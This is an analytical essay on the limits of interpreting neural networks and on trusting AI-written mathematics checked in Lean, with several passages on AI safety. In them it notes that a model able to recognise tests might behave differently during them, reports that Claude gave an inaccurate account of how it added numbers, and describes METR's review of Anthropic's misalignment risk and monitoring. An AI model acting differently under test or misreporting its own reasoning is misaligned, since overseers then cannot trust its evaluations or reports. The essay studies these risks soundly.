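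Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, treated each unit's positive and negative activity as two separate items. About 90% of these items had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in an older model, GPT-2 XL, had one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's units. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable. The 70% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, given the sample size. There is more doubt about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose.

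*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes a very different figure, from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts work together. At ten seconds per label, someone could read a label for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units in about five weeks without sleep, but there are about 47 billion pairs of units and many more combinations of three or four. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. A list of labels would not rule this out.

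### The case that networks are too complex to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should expect this sort of difficulty. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another through many weak connections. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not add up every neuron's contribution to a thought.

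Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model instead. They quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

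This argument is strong against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. The acronym diagram leaves out the model's information about geography, which a reader does not need to understand how the model completes acronyms. People can also study an explanation in stages, so the whole account does not have to fit in working memory at once.

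The objection that short explanations of a large neural network leave out exceptions is hard to answer. Much of the network's size may serve unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and many of the dangers lie in those cases. Someone who has grasped the main pattern may even be less likely to notice that an exception is coming.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports their doubts. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation of its behaviour held up less well when they slightly changed the format of the task. These failures are good reasons to distrust particular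 methods, but as with the microprocessor, they do not show that there is nothing to find inside the networks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative, representation engineering, in which researchers also look inside the network. They identify patterns of activity across many units, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthen or weaken them to change what the model does. This gives a causal account of the network in terms of coarse parts, so Hendrycks and Hiscott differ from mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly on whether to start from small parts or large ones.

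### The argument from expert systems

Cheng's *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (March 2026) uses a proof by contradiction to argue for the claim in its title.

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that described its behaviour for every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
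4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules could not describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The problem is that the third and fourth steps use "expert system" in two senses. In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. These systems worked in some narrow fields but were far less capable than today's language models. Their limits are evidence about rules that specialists could state and programmers could write by hand, but not about every possible set of rules, including ones that researchers might one day extract from a network. For example, no specialist could have dictated Thompson's chess table, yet each entry is a readable rule of the form "in this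 position, play this move", and following the rules was enough to hold off two masters.

A complete set of rules for a language model already exists, because a computer runs the model by following instructions such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to a third". A person can read each instruction, and together the instructions reproduce the model's calculations exactly. If this set of rules counts as an expert system, some expert systems are as capable as language models, and the fourth step is false. If it does not count because nobody could take in so many instructions, the obstacle is the number of rules.

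Cheng argues that the obstacle is what the paper calls representation mismatch, and explicitly denies that it is a matter of quantity. Language and logic consist of separate symbols, while the variables in a skilled performance or a neural network change continuously and all depend on one another. The paper's example is Cook Ding, the butcher in an ancient Chinese story, whose best wrist angle depends on factors such as the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut. Cheng thinks that no number of if-then rules could capture these relationships.

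Mathematicians describe continuous variables that depend on each other all the time, however. If *x* is the number of rabbits and *y* the number of foxes, a standard model of the two populations is

rate of change of *x* = *ax* − *bxy*
rate of change of *y* = *cxy* − *dy*,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers. Each population continuously affects the other, and two lines of symbols describe how. Cheng would say that such formulas only approximate reality, as mosaic tiles approximate a painting. That may be true of rabbits, but a neural network on a digital computer is already made of separate numbers. What survives of the objection is that equations for billions of interdependent variables might not simplify as these do. That is the problem of indivisible systems again, and the failure of expert systems does not tell us whether neural networks have it.

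People can also follow partial explanations of some abilities that the old expert systems lacked, such as writing rhyming verse, which is valuable by Cheng's standard. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

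Cheng accepts that studying features and circuits is worthwhile for understanding local causes. This more modest position is easier to defend than the claim that the valuable abilities are the same as the unexplainable ones.

### Why a smaller description might exist

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the best-developed reason for optimism. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by neural networks that generalise, meaning networks that perform well on data they have not seen. To generalise, a network must learn regularities in its training data, and anything with regularities has a shorter description than a full list of its details. So a network that generalises well must contain some structure for researchers to describe.

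That much is plausible, but a short description may be no easier to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out, compressing a computer file does not usually make it clearer. The regularities in human language might also consist of millions of small patterns with little in common. The principle depends on the stronger claim that these patterns fit together in a way that suits human minds, which is still a conjecture for large models.

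Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about timing. In an April 2025 essay, he hoped that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are busy but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. The comparison therefore suits their approach at least as well as his. It also suggests a goal short of complete understanding, since a doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without knowing how the brain works.

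Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, defines precisely when a small description of a system is faithful. Suppose that 1,000 units feed into an output unit, which switches on if their values total more than 500. The detailed description has 1,000 causes, and the coarse one has a single cause, the total. The coarse description is faithful if, whenever we change some of the units, the output predicted from the new total alone matches the output calculated from all the units. For example, raising one unit by 3 and lowering another by 3 leaves the total the same, so the coarse description correctly predicts that the output won't change.

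Here the coarse description is 1,000 times smaller but keeps everything that matters to the output. Suppose unit 7 can also switch the output off by itself. Two states with the same total can then give different outputs, so the coarse description is sometimes wrong. Adding unit 7 as a second cause fixes this. But if 400 units had special effects, the description would need 401 causes, too many for anyone to grasp.

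Causal abstraction therefore shows that small, faithful descriptions are possible without guaranteeing that a given network has one.

### Difficulties that a larger memory would not remove

Some of the difficulty may have little to do with working memory. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) examine learning opacity, people's lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training. They argue that this opacity comes from the complex dynamics of training, not from people's cognitive limits.

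One of their examples is a rule that biologists use as a simple model of population size:

next value = 4 × present value × (1 − present value).

A simple rule can produce results that are hard to predict. One such rule repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. People can easily hold this rule in mind, but they can't tell where it will lead without doing the calculation. Training a neural network can be similarly sensitive. In one experiment, a network learned when researchers drew its random starting weights from one range, but failed to learn when they used another. In another experiment, a change to a single training image, too small for people to see, reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

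Training also involves feedback, because the change to each weight depends on the current values of all the others and then affects how they change in the next step. Stein and Raidl add that the outcome depends on the order of the training examples as well as their content. Engineers who know the complete training procedure still often choose its settings by trial and error.

Stein and Raidl are right that holding a few more items in mind would not help much in predicting how training will turn out. But they separate the opacity of training too sharply from cognitive limits. A being that could do trillions of calculations in its head could easily predict the outcome, so the opacity depends on both the process and the person studying it. Humphreys's definition allows for this better because it makes opacity relative to a knower.

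The argument also concerns how a network came to have its weights, rather than what the finished network does with them. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood even though they couldn't have predicted how it evolved. A finished network might likewise have parts that people can understand, even if no one could have predicted them. Stein and Raidl suspect that some opacity is irreducible, but they also suggest that studying networks at the right coarse level may be promising.

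### Whether networks divide into nearly separate parts

Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about how networks are organised. Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. People can study such a system one part at a time, which they cannot do with an indivisible one.

Arithmetic provides some of the best evidence that a model's computation has separate parts. When Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they found one group of features that worked out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and another that estimated the total at about 92. Together, the two results give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the last-digit path failed, but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit.

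Questions about state capitals gave a similar result. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used features for Texas to reach "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A person who knows that the model goes from city to state and then from state to capital could have predicted the change.

The divisions in both examples are also untidy. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, though the same reasoning would have predicted 92. A direct path also linked Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several such parallel paths for almost every prompt, and concluded that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

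Features do not always match the categories people would use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them, but each feature they found was active for only some. Researchers can group such features by hand and name the group "say 'during'", but its members may differ from prompt to prompt, so the name can make the mechanism sound simpler than it is.

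The published examples are a poor guide to how common clear divisions are, because the researchers chose cases that had worked. The mechanisms may be less separable in the three-quarters of prompts that were unsuccessful, or the tools may have missed the divisions. Cammarata's results might eventually help settle this, but only if researchers can show that units with clear meanings also interact in a limited number of ways.

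### How much error an explanation may carry

The two sides also want explanations for different purposes. A diagram that covers most of the important influences may satisfy a researcher who is curious about how a model completes acronyms, but it cannot satisfy an inspector who has to rule out rare but dangerous behaviour. An explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's billion answers will be wrong about a million of them, and that million could include all the dangerous ones.

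Lindsey and colleagues accept this limit. They think their method might catch some safety problems, but say that finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe. Hendrycks and Hiscott largely agree, but they think researchers should put more of their effort into other approaches, while Lindsey and colleagues want to improve the tools so that they miss less.

Small errors also add up over a chain of causes. If each step of an explanation has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row are right is

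0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Ameisen and colleagues saw errors build up in this way. When they changed a feature, the substitute predicted the effects one layer later reasonably well, but its predictions got much worse over many layers. They also mislabeled one feature as "the answer ends in 5" when it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They found the mistake only because they could test the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, and no such complete test is available for a feature that seems to mean "harmful request".

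Reducing the error usually means adding parts. When the Anthropic team added features to their substitutes, the substitutes captured more of the original model's activity, but the features for saying "during" became more specialised. A fair test of Explanatory Optimism would set a maximum error for a given purpose, find the smallest explanation that meets it, and count the parts a person has to consider together. Repeating this for larger models would show whether that number grows with the model or levels off.

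## Checking and using results that no person can follow

The smallest adequate explanation of a large network may have thousands of interacting parts. Nobody could hold such an explanation in mind, so people using the network would have to rely on checks, specialists or other machines. Mathematicians have faced a similar situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with the help of a computer calculation too long for anyone to read.

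### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. To prove this, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then showed that a map containing it can be shrunk to a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needs five. So the original also needs only four, which contradicts the assumption.

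A person can easily hold this outline in mind. The computer's part took about 1,200 hours.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem on the grounds that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and check it. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko agreed that people had much better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had that Simon was. But that evidence came from experience with machines and programs, so he concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had made experiment part of mathematics.

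Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about evidence. Teller's reply also suggests that the difficulty predates computers, since people make mistakes when checking long proofs by hand. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify it as a whole, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

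### What a proof checker establishes

Programs called proof assistants do this kind of checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Lean is the most popular proof assistant today.

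Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why people can trust a program to check a proof written by an AI system. The checking program, or kernel, applies its rules literally and does not depend on the statistical methods that produced the proof. It is also short, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People can therefore rely on a small program they can inspect, without having to trust the large model that wrote the proof, which they can't inspect.

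The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. No positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to make the claim for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. In this case the mistake would come to light, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more troublesome, because its proof will pass.

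In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, around 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results.

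Checking a formal statement can be a large job. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the computer's check, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

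The code may also contain a different proof from the one people are reading. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. But someone who works through the paper is not studying the argument the computer checked.

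### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. The communities could respond so quickly because experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

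At that point people knew that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone knew why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Knowing that the hypothesis is true is enough for some purposes. For example, mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming it, and all of these now hold.

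On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two much shorter versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, without sleep, a person would need more than five years to read the original and about nine days to read the shortest version. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the original contained many unnecessary developments, so its length did not reliably show how difficult the reasoning was. It also warns that shorter code is not necessarily easy to understand.

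Michael Rubinstein's web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offers a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further claims that it does not fully prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step outline by Rubinstein. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Together, these two properties can restrict what an object can be. For example, a whole number that is divisible by a million and smaller than a million can only be zero.

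Within days, specialists had an outline that they might hold in mind, though only computers had checked some of its parts. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which let readers follow the argument step by step. AI systems did much of the writing, and people have not yet fully reviewed either account. A reader who finds a passage convincing still has to check that it matches the code.

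Other AI-written proofs were hard to follow even for experts. The day after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems, and she complained that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had the model Astra gather one set of claims that were scattered throughout the paper. An editor can fix bad writing, so it is an easier problem than an argument that can't be divided into parts.

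People can evidently explain some ideas that no person invented. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

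Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when nobody can follow a proof. Peter Scholze, in a statement quoted in *End of Civilization News*, calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research. One practical argument for his view is that people who know why a theorem is true can adapt its proof to new problems. That argument became weaker on 29 November, when Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions, taking three published theorems as given, while the first human-readable accounts of the proof were still incomplete.

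### Dividing the work

No one person understands every part of an airliner. The engine makers promise specific figures for thrust, weight and fuel use, and the wing designers rely on those figures without knowing how hot the turbine blades get. Similarly, programmers use another team's software to sort a list without reading its code.

Such boundaries reduce the number of relations anyone has to consider. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If engineers divide the parts into 20 groups of 50 that affect one another only through agreed connections, there are 1,225 pairs inside each group and 190 pairs of groups, or 24,690 in total. A specialist has to deal with only one group and its connections.

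Proof assistants divide a proof into parts with unusually clear boundaries. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a manager who sets a project's architecture while people around the world fill in the missing steps. A contributor needs to know only what a step assumes and what it must prove, and Lean's kernel rejects a step that does not fit. In 2020 Scholze, who still had doubts about one of his own theorems, challenged others to formalise it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

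Engineers can easily leave an assumption out of the agreed description of a part. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software stored one measure of sideways speed in a space that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. The measure never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and exceeded it within 40 seconds. The guidance system shut down and the rocket broke up. Each team could have understood its own part and still missed the problem, because it came from combining the software with the new flight path.

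Engineers set the boundaries between a system's parts before they build it, but nobody sets them inside a neural network, where even a question about a state capital can involve several parallel paths. A team could divide a billion weights among its members, but they would have no agreed connections between their shares to rely on.

### Labels written by another model

Researchers can also use a machine to do part of the interpretation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every unit of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first received passages of text with the unit's activation at each word, and proposed a short label. Then, given only the label and new text, it predicted the activation at each word. Each label's score was essentially the correlation between predicted and actual activations,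 so a perfect label would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

Suppose a unit responds equally to months and cities, but its label is "months". For the words "the", "June", "of" and "Paris", its activations might be 0, 10, 0 and 10, while those predicted from the label are 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two sets is about 0.58. A label can therefore get a middling score while leaving out half of what the unit responds to.

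Only about 1.7% of the units had labels that scored above 0.7. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Cammarata's more recent work excellent news because it suggests that labelling units one by one is feasible, but he thought the first reactions to it were exaggerated.

A more basic limitation is that the score measures how well a label predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does to the output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues found that even the 2023 labels with the highest scores had high error rates. When they intervened on the units, they found little or no evidence that the units played the causal role the labels suggested. Testing whether an explanation is faithful therefore requires intervening on the unit as well as predicting its activity.

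If machines write the labels, people mostly have to judge summaries. Nobody will check 307,200 labels carefully, but a person could check 300 chosen at random. Suppose all 300 are right. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the checker can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. That still allows about 3,000 wrong labels, and the sample gives no clue as to which they are. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises a wrong label. The professionals who studied Kaur and colleagues' charts often settled for an answer that merely looked plausible, and a fluent label gives a tired reader every chance to do the same.

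A second model could check the labels, and a third could summarise them. This saves more human time, but models with similar training may miss the same errors, in which case their agreement proves little. Lean avoids this problem because its kernel has an exact rule for what counts as a valid step, whereas nobody has such a rule for deciding whether "harmful request" is the right name for a feature.

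### Asking the model itself

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's reply when asked why it gave an answer is just another output. The model produces the reply word by word, as it produced the answer, and has no record of the weights and activations involved. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing invented court cases. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

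An example from Lindsey and colleagues supports him. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two separate paths to add 36 and 59, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

Sarkar's argument does not quite show that a model cannot accurately report how it produced an answer. He says its explanation cannot reflect that process if the model has no access to information about it. But as a transformer writes, its attention layers can use some results of its earlier internal processing, as well as the words it has written. Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude can report on a small set of its own representations also suggests that models have limited access to such information. So a model's explanation might sometimes be accurate, but people need evidence from inside the model to know when.

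Sarkar also points out that users often need an explanation of the output rather than of the system that produced it. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network that wrote it would probably confuse them. Similarly, nobody had to understand Claude to check the Riemann proof, because the proof contained all the evidence.

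### Assurance when nobody understands the internals

Checking the output is harder when the output is an action. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that experienced people can use systems responsibly without understanding them, if they have good judgment and some knowledge of what the systems can do. In one example, a security system flags someone as a threat, but a guard sees on the video that the person is unarmed and does nothing. If the same system controlled a weapon out of radio range, nobody could catch the mistake.

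The guard succeeds because a video is independent evidence that a person can judge at a glance. The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill also had experience, but they had no such evidence. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a human supervisor may lack the understanding or time to step in. Their proposal therefore suits cases where the user can check the answer separately, and it gives much less assurance about a system whose work is too fast or too difficult to check.

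Testing a system before use also has limits. By the same arithmetic as for the labels, testers would need about three million trials without a failure to be fairly confident that a model fails less than once in a million. Even then, the conclusion holds only if the trials resemble real use, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

An October 2026 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that nobody intended). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. It described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently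 ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A developer can soundly argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, even without knowing anything about its internal workings. But the developer has to make the argument again for each more capable model, and at some point it will fail. The developer would then need good evidence about what the model is inclined to do, or safeguards that work regardless.

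Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Some examples missing from the public version of the review led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who have not seen those examples have to trust METR's judgment.
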